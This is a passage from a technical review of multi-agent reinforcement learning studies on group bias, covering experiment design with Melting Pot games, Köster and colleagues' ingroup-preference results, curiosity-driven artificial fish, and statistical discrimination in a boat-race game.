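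Now suppose that half the others give the agent a point and the other half rob it of a point and keep it. An informed agent approaches only the friends and averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An uninformed agent averages 0 whether it approaches everyone (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0) or nobody, so the information is again worth 0.5.

| | Payoff does not depend on group | Payoff depends on group |
|---|---|---|
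| **No conflict** | 1. All friendly: every partner yields +1. Value 1 − 1 = 0 | 2. Two conventions: a match pays 1, a mismatch 0. Value 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| **Conflict** | 4. All robbers: every partner takes a point. Value 0 − 0 = 0 | 3. Friends and robbers: half yield +1, half −1. Value 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

Comparing only the all-friendly world with the world of friends and robbers would not isolate the effect of conflict. If a group representation appeared only among the robbers' victims, the cause could be either conflict or the usefulness of group information, because those agents experienced conflict and also had a use for the information. The world of two conventions separates these explanations because group information is useful there without conflict. If usefulness is what matters, group representations should appear in that world about as often as in the world of friends and robbers. If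 conflict has an additional effect, the representations should be clearer in the world of friends and robbers. The all-robbers world tests whether conflict makes agents sort others into groups even when the sorting has no use.

In both worlds with a value of 0.5, the agent earns one point less when it makes a mistake, whether it mismatches, avoids a friend or approaches a robber. However, an informed agent averages 0.5 points per meeting in the world with friends and robbers and 1 point in the other. Adding half a point to every meeting with a friend or robber, including those the agent declines, removes this difference without changing the best choice, as long as the agent cannot affect how many meetings it has.

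The calculation treats the others' behaviour as fixed, but learning agents may change theirs. Two groups with different conventions would both gain by adopting a single one, and group information would then no longer be useful. The experiment therefore needs a way to keep the conventions apart, such as partners that do not learn, or groups that get more reward from different resources. It is also safer to fix the groups by rule, because learning agents may not form alliances unprompted. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) report in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* that independently trained agents failed to discover beneficial alliances in simple models of economic competition.

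The value of knowing a partner's group also depends on what else the agent can observe. If the agent can watch the partner gather the first resource just before they meet, knowing the group adds nothing. For a real game, the experimenter can estimate the value by training additional agents, some with a reliable group label over every figure's head and some without it, with everything else the same. The difference in their final rewards is a rough estimate, since neither set will have learned to play perfectly. The experimenter should do this before analyzing the networks.

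### Keeping other differences out

The most troublesome of these differences is the amount of contact, since agents learn to avoid those that rob them. With two conventions, every meeting reveals which one the partner follows, but an agent that mistakenly avoids a friendly agent never discovers its mistake. Attacks reduce contact further when they remove the victim from the map. In Clean Up, one of the games that Agapiou and colleagues describe, a player hit by the beam disappears for 50 steps, and in their Territory games two hits remove a player permanently.

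A small, crowded map only partly solves the problem of unequal contact. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) puts all the apples on its small two-player map in a dense central grove to force the agents to interact. This layout would increase contact in both conditions but would not make it equal. A stricter remedy is to have the environment bring agents together on a schedule, keep them in view of each other for a fixed number of steps, and show an agent what the other would have done even if that agent declines to interact.

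How often agents receive rewards also differs between the environments. An agent among robbers soon learns to avoid everyone, and then receives no reward from which to learn anything else. Rescaling rewards, as the learning algorithms in *Melting Pot 2.0* do, corrects for their size but does not help when there are none. Supplying food at the same rate in every condition, independently of the other agents, ensures that some reward remains available.

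Experimenters often add small extra rewards to get learning started, but in conflictual games these can spoil the comparison. Agents in Paintball: Capture the Flag rarely capture a flag by accident, so Agapiou and colleagues gave the opponents they trained for this game an extra point for every hit. Agents trained this way are rewarded for aggression itself, so they don't need to learn that aggression helps them win.

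Gathering and Wolfpack show why task difficulty matters. If fighting takes more skill than cooperating, a network trained on conflict may have less capacity left for anything else, or may need more training before it can use group information at all. To reduce this risk, the experimenter can give both conditions the same actions, for instance a single beam that starts every interaction, friendly or hostile. The environments can also include a setting that changes only the difficulty. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) studies chases in which slower pursuers need more teamwork. Its training method still produced captures when pursuers moved at 50% of the evader's speed, while every competing method failed below 80%. With a setting like this, the experimenter can adjust both conditions until agents that see the group label do equally well, then compare networks at equal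 performance as well as after equal training.

The number of others an agent has to remember affects the value of group information. Suppose the agent meets each partner ten times and can recognise it. With two conventions, the agent needs the group label only at the first meeting, so without the label it loses 0.5 points over ten meetings, or 0.05 per meeting. The same holds among friends and robbers if the agent approaches each stranger once to find out what it is like. In both worlds, ten meetings with each partner cut the value of group information per meeting to a tenth, and remembering individuals works nearly as well as knowing groups. McKee and colleagues drew the five players of each episode at random from a population of 30. Drawing partners this way keeps strangers common, but the population should be the same size in both conditions.

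Cooperative and conflictual episodes should contain the same number of meetings between agents, which an equal number of steps does not guarantee. In most of the matrix games of *Melting Pot 2.0*, an episode runs for at least 1,000 steps and then has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each further 100, which makes about 2,000 steps on average. Games with a winner can end much sooner. An agent whose episodes end early has less time to learn which agents belong together and less use for that knowledge.

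The opponents may also improve during training. In a zero-sum game, the agent's reward can stay flat while it and its opponents all become much more skilled, so the reward curve does not measure how much any of them has learned. Partners in a cooperative game improve too, but their improvement makes the agent's task easier. Experimenters can remove this difference by using other players that do not learn. Agapiou and colleagues built some such players by training a network to pursue several simple goals and then writing a short program that switches between the goals when certain events occur. The same method could produce players that help one group and rob another. However, the learner would then meet groups that the experimenter designed, so the experiment could no longer show whether groups emerge on their own.

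### What a marker gives away

If red always means one team and blue the other, a network can store a response to each colour in its weights during training and never update it. Success there supports only a claim of group bias. The colours in Gathering reveal even more, because the display has already converted them into "teammate" and "opponent", so an agent trained with it could not have learned the conversion.

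Reshuffling the colours at the start of every episode prevents the network from storing what a particular colour means. The agent has to find out during the episode which colour is friendly and remember it. But if teammates share a colour and the agent can see its own, it can simply prefer figures that match itself. Although that rule is more general than "approach red", it doesn't require learning who sides with whom. Painting the agent a neutral grey prevents this. Success then shows that the agent learned from experience what a colour means, though it may have learned only that approaching green figures currently brings reward.

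The experimenter can also give each colour to half of each group. Colour then carries no information about membership, and an agent that still succeeds must be using something else, such as conduct. A partial overlap is more informative because colour and conduct sometimes indicate different groups. If colour indicates the right group 80 per cent of the time, an agent that goes by colour in the world with two conventions earns 0.8 points per meeting, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for full knowledge. Among friends and robbers, it approaches the half of all figures that wear the friendlier colour and earns 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, compared with 0 for guessing and 0.5 for full knowledge. In both worlds, using colour adds 0.3 points over guessing and learning from conduct can add up to 0.2 more, so the experimenter can use the reward to measure how much an agent has learned beyond colour.

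Removing the marker gives the best evidence that an agent infers membership, because the agent then has only behaviour to infer it from. If all figures look identical, the agent loses track of them whenever they leave its window and has to start again, which may make membership useless in practice. If each figure has its own appearance, unrelated to its group and different in each episode, the agent can remember what it saw each one do. However, it might then succeed by keeping a separate record of every individual rather than by representing groups.

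### Test beds in 2026

*Melting Pot* is the most useful starting point because it covers all three kinds of reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it to test how trained agents cope with unfamiliar players. Each test scenario combines a substrate, meaning the map and its rules, with a background population of these players. Agents may train on the substrate but not in the scenario. The second version, by Agapiou and colleagues, has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Its games differ widely in what a player's appearance reveals.

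| Game | Players | Reward structure | What players look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination: Arena | 8 | All gain by collecting the same resource | Identical |
| Bach or Stravinsky: Arena | 8 | Partners gain by matching but prefer different resources | Blue or orange, according to role |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | All gain from a single crop, but two groups of eight prefer different crops | The colour last planted, or white after eating |
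| Paintball: King of the Hill | Two teams | Teams compete to control the centre | Red team and blue team |
| Hidden Agenda | 5 | Zero-sum between four crewmates and one impostor | Nothing shows the role |
| Territory: Open | 9 | Individuals compete for walls | A unique colour each |

Some of these games have features that complicate the comparison. In Bach or Stravinsky, players are rewarded for an interaction only if their colours differ. An agent that learns to seek out the other colour has learned something about the rewards, but in a choice test this might look like a preference for the outgroup. In Paintball, players cannot hit their teammates, so an agent never has to learn to avoid shooting them. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player's colour shows what it last did, so it is hard to tell whether an agent is responding to the colour as a group marker or as a record of behaviour.

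None of the games supplies the four-cell design ready-made, but Melting Pot's matrix games have most of the parts. In these games, players gather resources and then confront one another, as in the coordination game of Köster and colleagues. The share of each resource in a player's collection serves as the probability of choosing the corresponding row or column of a payoff table, and each player receives the expected payoff,

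r = vᵀ A w

where v and w are the shares held by the player and its partner, and A is the table. Replacing A changes the game without changing the map. A table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere gives pure coordination, for example, and the rock-paper-scissors table gives a zero-sum game in which everyone is a rival. For two conventions, the experimenter can keep the coordination table and add partners that always collect one resource, which Agapiou and colleagues have already trained for their scenarios. Friends and robbers would take some programming, because the payoff has to depend on who meets whom. Bach or Stravinsky provides a precedent, since it already ignores meetings between players of the same role.

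In the benchmark experiments of *Melting Pot 2.0*, each agent trained for a billion steps and always in the same role. That would have to change for the test that moves agents to the other team, because they need to have played on both. It is also worth checking that the agents have learned the game at all. On several groups of games, including rock-paper-scissors and Capture the Flag, the benchmark agents scored close to random when they met unfamiliar players.

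The software is usable but no longer changes much, though its maintainers say they plan to extend it in the coming years. It installs as a standard Python package, Google DeepMind's *dm-meltingpot*. The newest version on Google DeepMind's *Releases* page, 2.4.0, consists of small corrections. In mid-2026, the *Melting Pot* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code change as ten months old. Researchers have continued to build on the software. *marl-jax* (2023) is a framework for training agents on its games. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) used six Melting Pot games, including Stag Hunt, Chicken and Pure Coordination, training agents on five and testing them on the one left out.

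*SocialJax* (2025) is a newer suite for sequential social dilemmas, the family of games that includes Gathering and Wolfpack. These games are mixed-motive by definition. They suit a study of how cooperation breaks down, but an experimenter would have to add the group-dependent payoffs, and probably the markers too. Gathering is simple enough to rebuild with more players, two teams and neutral colours. Unlike the matrix games, it would then include conflict that the agents start themselves because resources are scarce.

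## Testing agents for ingroup preference: results from a cooperative game

Köster and colleagues provide the best method so far for measuring group bias in trained agents, because they controlled how much contact agents had with the other colour and then tested each agent's preference on its own.

The researchers trained eight red and eight blue agents in the coordination game on two servers, each running separate eight-player episodes. One server always filled each episode with players of one colour. The other mixed the colours in a ratio fixed for each training run, from 8:0 (no mixing) to 4:4, and either colour could be the majority. An agent played about half its episodes on each server, so even at 4:4 most of the players it met were its own colour. At 6:2, 12 of the 28 possible pairs on the mixed server are red with blue, which is 43 per cent, or 21 per cent averaged over both servers.

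| Ratio on the mixed server | Average share of fellow players of the other colour, both servers together |
|---|---|
| 8:0 | 0% |
| 7:1 | 13% |
| 6:2 | 21% |
| 5:3 | 27% |
| 4:4 | 29% |

An agent's colour did not predict its behaviour, unlike in *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, where colour was correlated with whether an agent helped to row a shared boat. Colour could still have come to matter indirectly if the red agents had started collecting one resource and the blue agents another, because each agent would then have earned more with its own colour. Köster and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at all five ratios with only one kind of resource in each episode, so that the two colours could not develop different conventions.

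### The choice test

Counting who interacts with whom during ordinary play is a poor measure of an agent's preference, because the count also depends on what the other agents do. Köster and colleagues showed this by putting four agents trained only on an evenly mixed server into a game with four agents from the 6:2 condition. The evenly trained agents had more interactions with their own colour because the biased agents affected whom they met.

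The choice test removes this influence. The experimenters copy an agent during training and freeze the copy's weights. They place the copy in a small environment with resources and two other figures, one red and one blue. Neither figure can move or act, and both wear the headband that marks a player as ready to interact. Their positions vary at random, so a habit of turning left cannot be mistaken for a preference. The trial ends when the agent interacts with one of the figures, or after 1,000 steps.

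Köster and colleagues ran these tests every 5 million training steps, on six agents of each colour, and pooled the results over periods of 30 million steps. Each period averaged about 50 trials. An agent without a preference chooses red half the time, and one with the strongest possible bias always or never does. With 50 trials, the standard error for an agent that chooses at random is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the test can easily detect a strong bias in a single agent, but detecting a weak one requires averaging over several agents.

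### How the bias responds to contact, colour and layout

During training at 6:2, agents interacted with their own colour more, relative to the other colour, than chance would predict. This held across five runs for both majority agents (t(4) = 13.7) and minority agents (t(4) = 12.1). The minority result is more striking because each of these agents had six potential partners of the other colour and only one of its own.

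Köster and colleagues seem to have miscalculated the frequencies expected by chance in this comparison, though the mistake probably does not favour their conclusion. They give 30 in 44 for pairs within the majority, 2 in 44 for pairs within the minority and 12 in 44 for mixed pairs, which counts each same-colour pair twice but each mixed pair only once. Counting every pair twice gives 30, 2 and 24 in 56. The corrected figures would make the bias larger, unless the log of interactions also counted same-colour pairs twice and mixed pairs once.

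In the choice test, agents of both colours developed a preference for their own colour early in training, then gradually lost it if they had any contact with the other colour. Köster and colleagues report that the agents took longer to unlearn the bias than to acquire it. The bias over the whole of training was smaller when the mixed server had more players of the other colour. At 8:0, where the colours never met, the bias was at its maximum and did not decline. These results agree in direction with Allport's contact hypothesis.

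The bias also depended on how different the two colours looked, and it shrank as they became more alike. Köster and colleagues repeated the experiment with two pairs of purples. The original red and blue are 212 units apart, measured as the straight-line distance between their red, green and blue values, and the two pairs of purples are 141 and 71 units apart.

Two further layouts changed who could interact with whom. In one, a wall separated the colours, but the agents could see past it. The bias was very high in this layout, from which Köster and colleagues conclude that agents need rewarding interactions to overcome it, and that seeing the other colour is not enough. This differs from the mere exposure effect, in which people tend to like things more after simply seeing them often. However, the agents may also learn that figures of the other colour are not worth approaching, because heading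 for one across the wall brings no reward.

The other layout divided the map into eight cells. Seven of them had one starting point for a red agent and one for a blue agent, so an agent there met the other colour or nobody. The bias disappeared at every ratio except 8:0. Köster and colleagues report no preference for the other colour, though one might expect it if only the amount of contact mattered, since these agents mostly interacted with the other colour. Perhaps they still met enough of their own colour to learn that interacting with it was equally rewarding.

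### How familiarity could produce the bias

Köster and colleagues attribute the bias to familiarity, meaning how often an agent has had rewarding interactions with figures that look a certain way. When a red agent's early, random firing hits another player and earns a reward, the agent becomes more likely to approach and fire when it sees a similar figure. Most of its early partners are red, so it learns to do this with red figures first. Some of this learning carries over to blue figures, and more would if the colours were more alike. The agent then seeks out red figures, which gives it more practice with them. But it can't avoid blue figures altogether, and meeting them is just as rewarding, so it eventually learns to respond to them as well as it does to red ones.

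A toy calculation reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose an agent stores only two numbers, its estimates of the reward from meeting a red and from meeting a blue. Both start at 0. Every meeting is worth 1 point, and moves the estimate for that colour 1 per cent of the way towards 1. After n meetings with a colour, the estimate is

V = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Let one meeting in five be with a blue figure, which is about the share at 6:2.

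| Meetings so far | Estimate for red | Estimate for blue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 230 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 700 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 1,500 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The difference peaks after about 230 meetings and takes almost 500 more to fall by half, so the bias fades more slowly than it forms. If the agent never meets a blue, as in the 8:0 condition or behind the wall, the estimate for blue stays at 0 and the difference grows to 1 and stays there. If each meeting with a red also raised the estimate for blue a little, as it might when both are shades of purple, the difference would be smaller throughout. The calculation leaves out the agent's own choices, and since an agent that seeks out reds meets fewer blues, a real bias should take longer to fade.

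### Telling individuals apart

In the experiments so far, figures of the same colour were equally good partners. Köster and colleagues then gave the agents a reason to distinguish individuals. Normally, two players that interact freeze for 16 steps, disappear for 50 and start again elsewhere. In the new version, one agent of each colour caused a longer freeze, which left its partner less time to collect resources and interact. Every figure had one pixel that identified it. The mixed server ran at a ratio of 7:1, so agents had little experience with the other colour.

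The experimenters used the choice test again, this time with the undesirable agent and a plain figure of the same colour. Agents learned to avoid the undesirable individual in both groups when the extra freeze was long, and in neither when it was short. At intermediate lengths, they were better at avoiding it in their own group than in the other. When the distinguishing pixel was darker, agents needed a longer freeze to reach the same level of avoidance.

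Preferring one's own colour can make sense under these conditions. Suppose a normal meeting is worth r and a meeting with an undesirable agent is worth r − c. If a red agent can recognise the undesirable red but not the undesirable blue, it can expect r from a red it chooses but only r − c/8 from a blue, since one of the eight blues is undesirable. Köster and colleagues offer much the same explanation, and add that agents may generalise too readily from one bad partner to the whole outgroup.

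They also found that group bias was larger in runs where agents were worse at telling outgroup members apart than ingroup members. The correlation was 0.63 with the brighter pixel and 0.58 with the darker one, over 13 runs each. With so few runs, these estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 0.12 to 0.88 and 0.04 to 0.86.

The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Poor individuation could make agents wary of the outgroup, but agents that avoid the outgroup have fewer chances to learn to tell its members apart. The length of the freeze differed between runs too, and may have affected both measures. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by keeping the freeze constant and using the scheduled meetings described earlier to set the amount of contact directly.

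### How much evidence one population provides

Köster and colleagues report a very strong effect of contact on bias, with F(4, 50) = 600.3. The 50 degrees of freedom come from treating 60 agents, six of each colour at each of the five ratios, as independent data points, but the agents at each ratio were not independent because they had trained together and shaped one another's habits.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If n agents come from the same run, and ρ is the share of the variation in bias that comes from differences between runs, the agents are worth

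n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 12 agents and a ρ of 0.5, that is 12 / 6.5, or fewer than two. The true value of ρ is unknown here, and the F statistic could be far too large.

The 6:2 condition has better support because Köster and colleagues repeated it four times and analysed the results with a model that treats agents as nested within runs. The other ratios appear to rest on one run for each version of the game. Still, contact reduced the bias under several changes of colour and layout, which would be unlikely if contact had no effect. This makes the direction of the result convincing, though its exact size is much less certain.

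Training one population in cooperation and one in conflict gives only one data point per condition, however many agents each population contains. The experimenter therefore needs several independently trained populations per condition, and should treat the population as the unit of analysis.

### A preference without a group category

The two-number agent in the toy calculation would pass the choice test. For most of its training it would prefer red figures to blue ones, though it has no variable for who belongs with whom and doesn't need information about its own colour. In the experiments by Köster and colleagues, an agent's own colour was always the one it had met more often, or at least the one it had first learned to associate with reward. An agent that had only learned to approach familiar-looking figures would therefore behave like one that recognised its own group.

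There is little reason to expect more than this from a game in which group membership does not affect reward. The analyses, including those in the supplement, cover only behaviour, so they cannot settle the question either.

An agent could also represent group membership accurately and have no preference, because partners from both groups bring equal reward. The fading of the bias is therefore not evidence that the agents lost their representation of the groups or never had one.

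Although Köster and colleagues included no conflict, they expect their effects to be stronger where interactions can be directly punishing, and the toy calculation supports this. If every blue figure took a point from the agent, the estimate for blue would fall towards −1. The agent would then avoid blues and have few chances to correct the estimate if they later became friendly. Conflict could thus produce a larger and longer-lasting bias than cooperation in agents that store only two numbers. A difference between the two populations in the choice test would therefore not show that one represents groups more clearly.

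The safer test proposed earlier, with unfamiliar figures in unfamiliar colours, would make the options equally familiar, and it can be run as a choice test. The agent would watch green figures interact with its old partners and yellow figures interact equally often with strangers, then choose between a new green figure and a new yellow one. The agent is a copy with frozen weights, but its recurrent memory still works, so it could use what it had just watched.

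### Artificial fish that prefer the colour they grew up with

Familiarity can also produce a preference when the environment gives no reward. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, recreated an experiment by Engeszer, Ryan and Parichy, who had reared zebrafish with companions of one of two pigment types. The real fish later preferred the type they had grown up with, whatever their own pigment. McGraw and colleagues gave each virtual fish a neural network and a forward-facing camera of 64 by 64 pixels. They raised four orange fish together in one white virtual cup and four blue fish in another.

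The only reward was for curiosity. In one of the four versions that McGraw and colleagues tried, a part of the network condenses each picture into a short list of numbers, x. Another part, f, predicts the next list from the current one and the fish's action, a. The reward is the size of the error,

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − xₜ₊₁‖

so the fish earns more when something happens that it failed to predict. In a plain white cup, the least predictable things are the other fish. McGraw and colleagues argue that the fish therefore learn to keep their companions in view.

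The learning rate declined during training, and the experimenters froze the networks before testing. They placed each fish between a shoal of the familiar colour and one of the other colour and recorded how much time it spent near each, over 1,000 trials of 3,000 steps. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023), an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the fish in both shoals made identical swimming movements but stayed in place, so that neither shoal could attract the test fish by moving differently.

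In that earlier version, the artificial fish spent an average of 85.9 per cent of their time with the familiar colour. Five of the eight spent more than 90 per cent of their time with it, and the other three only 55 to 63 per cent. The real zebrafish spent about 62 per cent. When McGraw and colleagues released all eight artificial fish into one tank, they stayed closer to their own colour than to the other. In the 2024 experiments, the agents preferred the familiar colour with all four versions of curiosity.

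Two controls support the explanation, showing that the preference depended on both social experience and a motive to learn from it. Fish that grew up alone showed little or no preference for either colour, as did fish whose curiosity reward McGraw and colleagues had reduced to a thousandth of its normal strength.

A preference for the familiar is surprising in curious fish, which should be drawn to a colour they have never seen. McGraw and colleagues explain that the preference appears because learning stops. Following companions was rewarding while they were still unpredictable, and the habit remains once the network can no longer change. They expect that fish that kept learning would go on looking for new things and probably would not prefer their group. The agents in the coordination game, by contrast, kept learning between tests, and their bias faded because they had rewarding contact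 with the other colour. The fish never met the other colour in training, so their situation is most like the 8:0 condition, and the experiment cannot show whether contact would have removed their preference.

The objection to the choice test applies even more strongly to the fish. Each grew up only with fish of its own colour, so its own colour was again also the familiar one. The researchers could have separated the two by rearing an orange fish among blue ones, as in the original zebrafish experiment. That would show whether a fish matches others to itself or follows the colour it knows, but not whether it represents a group.

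The design of the network suggests that these fish show a strong group bias without meeting the definition of a group representation. As McGraw and colleagues describe it, the part that chooses actions has layers for processing the picture and selecting a movement, but no recurrent memory. Once its weights are frozen, its choices depend only on what is in front of the camera. It cannot watch unfamiliar fish take sides and use what it saw a moment later, so it cannot carry group membership over to a new colour. The agents of Köster and colleagues have a memory and could in principle meet the definition, but an ordinary choice between red and blue does not require them to use that memory.

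## Separating group labels from knowledge of individuals

In the main experiments of Köster and colleagues, red and blue figures were equally good partners. But choosing by colour can be sensible when colour predicts something about a partner. If most red figures are reliable and most blue ones are not, an agent that knows nothing else about a red stranger and a blue one should pick the red one. Economists call this statistical discrimination, in which the chooser cannot see the quality that matters and relies on a visible feature that has accompanied it in the past. Taste-based discrimination, by contrast, is simply a preference for one group.

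After watching the strangers for a while, the agent could judge each one by its behaviour, and colour would add little information. Trained agents may keep using colour and lose reward as a result.

### A boat race with strangers

*Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, published in June 2025, describes a game in which six players cross a river in two-seat boats, eight times per episode. Before each race, barriers close off the boats while the players move about freely. When the barriers lift, the players pair up by taking seats, and no one can force their way into a full boat. Apples on the water and the far bank provide the reward, so players benefit from crossing quickly.

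Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, an earlier version of the study, give the rules of rowing. If both players paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. If either flails instead, the boat has a one-in-ten chance of moving at each step, and a partner who is paddling loses half a point. These rules produce a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Its payoffs satisfy

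R > T ≥ P > S

where R is the payoff for cooperating with a cooperator, T for defecting on one, P for defecting on a defector, and S for cooperating with a defector. Since R is larger than T, nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, which is the main difference from the prisoner's dilemma.

Only one of the six players learns. The experimenters draw the other five from a population in which half always paddle (cooperators) and half always flail (defectors). Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge, a two-by-two pattern of dark grey or white pixels that identifies it for that episode only. In training, the experimenters set how strongly colour predicts cooperation, from not at all to perfectly. After a billion steps, they freeze the learner's network and test it for 600 episodes with a new population in which colour does not predict cooperation.

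In the first race of the test, an agent's best strategy is to use what it has already learned about colour, because it knows nothing else. In later races, it does best by looking for badges whose owners have paddled, so colour should no longer matter by the eighth race. Because the partners do not learn, each trained agent is much closer to being an independent data point than the agents in the coordination game were.

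### The discrimination index

To measure what an agent goes by, the experimenters record the shares of its partners that were purple cooperators (P_pc), purple defectors (P_pd), teal cooperators (P_tc) and teal defectors (P_td). The discrimination index is

D = |P_pc − P_pd| + |P_tc − P_td| − |P_pc − P_tc| − |P_pd − P_td|

The first two terms measure how much a partner's behaviour mattered within each colour, and the last two measure how much colour mattered among partners who behaved alike. D is therefore positive when the agent chose more by behaviour and negative when it chose more by colour.

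| Agent | P_pc | P_pd | P_tc | P_td | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards purple | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Leans towards cooperators | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0 − 0 = 0.6 |
| Chooses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Accepts only purple cooperators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0 |

The last two agents both score zero, although they behave very differently. An experimenter who uses the index should therefore report its two halves separately. The halves are 0 and 0 for the random agent, and 1 and 1 for the agent that requires both colour and conduct.

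### What the agents learned

Without help, the agents chose by colour in the last race as well as the first. Their bias grew roughly linearly with the strength of the correlation between colour and cooperation in training. In theory, the bias should instead show a threshold, because even a slight correlation makes one colour the better first choice every time. The researchers suggest that the agents were hedging, since a weak correlation in the population will often fail to hold among the five partners drawn at random for an episode.

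Recurrent memory reduced the agents' bias surprisingly little. Agents without it discriminated most and earned least, as one would expect, since they could not recall who rowed well, but agents with it stayed biased too. The 2021 version reports how bias changed within an episode, using an index that counts boats instead of shares and has the opposite sign, so higher numbers mean more choice by colour. An agent that always chose one colour would score between about 28 and 48. Over eight races, the average score fell from 6.8 to 4.6 with memory and rose from 8.7 to 13.2 without it.

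The agents also showed little sign of individuation. They rejoined their previous partner about a third of the time, compared with one in five by chance, but the researchers found no evidence that they preferred particular individuals. The researchers attributed the higher rate to disqualifications, which remove players who fail to cross in time and so leave fewer partners to choose from.

A visible sign of past cooperation made much more difference. In some versions of the experiment, the learner saw a crown on any player who had paddled for at least 75 per cent of its rowing in the latest race. The experimenters varied how soon the crown faded. Crowns that faded early reduced the bias a little. When the crown lasted until the next choice of partner, the agents on average chose partners by behaviour at every level of training bias except the highest, where colour had predicted cooperation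 perfectly and the crown had added no information. These agents also earned more.

Agents that can see the crown don't need to remember, so its success suggests that the other agents lacked usable information and had no fixed preference for a colour. The researchers also recommend such signs as an easy fix for systems already in use, with no retraining. Their results do not show that this would work, because the agents that used the crowns had trained with them. An agent that first encountered a crown in the test would have had no chance to learn what it meant.

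Part of the study's mathematical model shows how much an agent must know about individuals to overcome a colour bias. Suppose it recognises and picks a cooperator with probability ω, and otherwise picks purple with probability b. If it has no tendency to return to earlier partners and colour predicts nothing, the index reduces to

D = ω − (1 − ω)|2b − 1|

With b = 0.9, the agent must recognise cooperators about 44 per cent of the time before D becomes positive. The researchers estimate ω in trained agents as the share of races in which they sat with a cooperator, which overstates it. An agent that recognises nobody and picks at random would still sit with a cooperator half the time, so its estimated ω would be 0.5 when the true value is 0.

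### Why agents that maximise reward stay biased

The researchers give two reasons why agents choose partners by colour. Tracking behaviour is hard because an ideal agent would have to watch all three boats while rowing its own, work out who was paddling, and remember their badges until the next race. Choosing by colour also limits an agent's chances to learn that the habit is wrong. An agent that has learned to prefer purple spends most races with purple partners, who mostly cooperate in training, and this reinforces its preference. When it does try a teal partner, it usually earns less.

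Training may also have given the agents too little reason to learn anything better. The 2021 version gives formulas for the total payoff of several strategies. The table shows the resulting payoffs for eight races with R = 3 and S = 0, for two values of the probability that a partner of the preferred colour cooperates.

| Strategy | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose by colour | 12.0 | 21.6 |
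| Choose by colour, but keep a partner who cooperates | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| Choose by colour once, then pick only known cooperators | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Know all the cooperators from the start | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Remembering a single good partner gains an agent 9 points when colour predicts nothing about cooperation, but only about 2 when colour predicts it correctly nine times in ten. The gain falls almost linearly as colour becomes more predictive, which may help explain why the bias rose linearly. However, this can't be the whole explanation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that even agents trained with no link between colour and cooperation showed only a slight tendency to choose partners by behaviour. These agents had the most to gain from tracking individuals, so the difficulty of the task must account for much of their failure to do so.

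Some of that difficulty may lie in the training method. In the 2021 version, the algorithm trained the recurrent memory on stretches of 100 steps, while a race lasted 300. A pair that crosses quickly stops rowing well before the race ends, and another 70 steps pass before the boats open again. The rowing and the choice it should inform therefore often fall into different stretches, and the algorithm then has no direct way to reinforce remembering the rowing for use in that choice. Tests of whether agents learn about individuals should use stretches longer than the usual gap between evidence and choice.

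### The cost of storing individuals

Sorting by group might also be the better policy for an agent with limited memory. Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023), in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, score a way of representing others by

U′ = (1 − λ)U − λC

where U is the reward the agent can obtain with that representation, C is the amount of information it has to store, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much storage counts. If describing one individual takes h bits, then describing M individuals separately costs

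M × h

Describing K groups, and recording which group each individual belongs to, costs

K × h + M × log₂K

With ten individuals, two groups and 20 bits per description, that is 200 bits for individuals and 50 for groups.

Taylor-Davies and Lucas tested the trade-off in a simulation where a learner chooses whom to imitate on a grid and does best by copying those who value the same places as it does. Storing information about individuals was always at least as good as storing information about groups when the simulation gave storage little weight, and the reverse was true when it gave storage a lot of weight. In between, storing group information worked better the more alike the group's members were.

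In the boat race, however, the agent needs to know only whether each partner cooperates, which takes one bit. Storing five partners separately takes 5 bits, while storing two groups and each partner's membership takes 2 + 5 = 7. Groups save memory there only because colour is visible, so the agent need not store membership, and 2 bits are enough however many partners there are. In experiments that remove the marker to see whether agents infer membership from conduct, a group variable therefore saves no memory over a list of individuals if membership predicts only whether a figure is friendly. It starts to save memory when membership predicts several things at once, such as which resource a figure brings, whom it defends and whom it attacks.

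Applying the argument to trained networks requires an extra assumption, because the reward did not penalize the boat-race agents for using more of their 128 memory units. An experimenter can test the argument by training otherwise identical agents with different numbers of memory units, for example 16, 64 and 256. If limited storage is what leads agents to use labels, those with the smallest memories should rely on labels most.

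### Learners that see a label and a reputation

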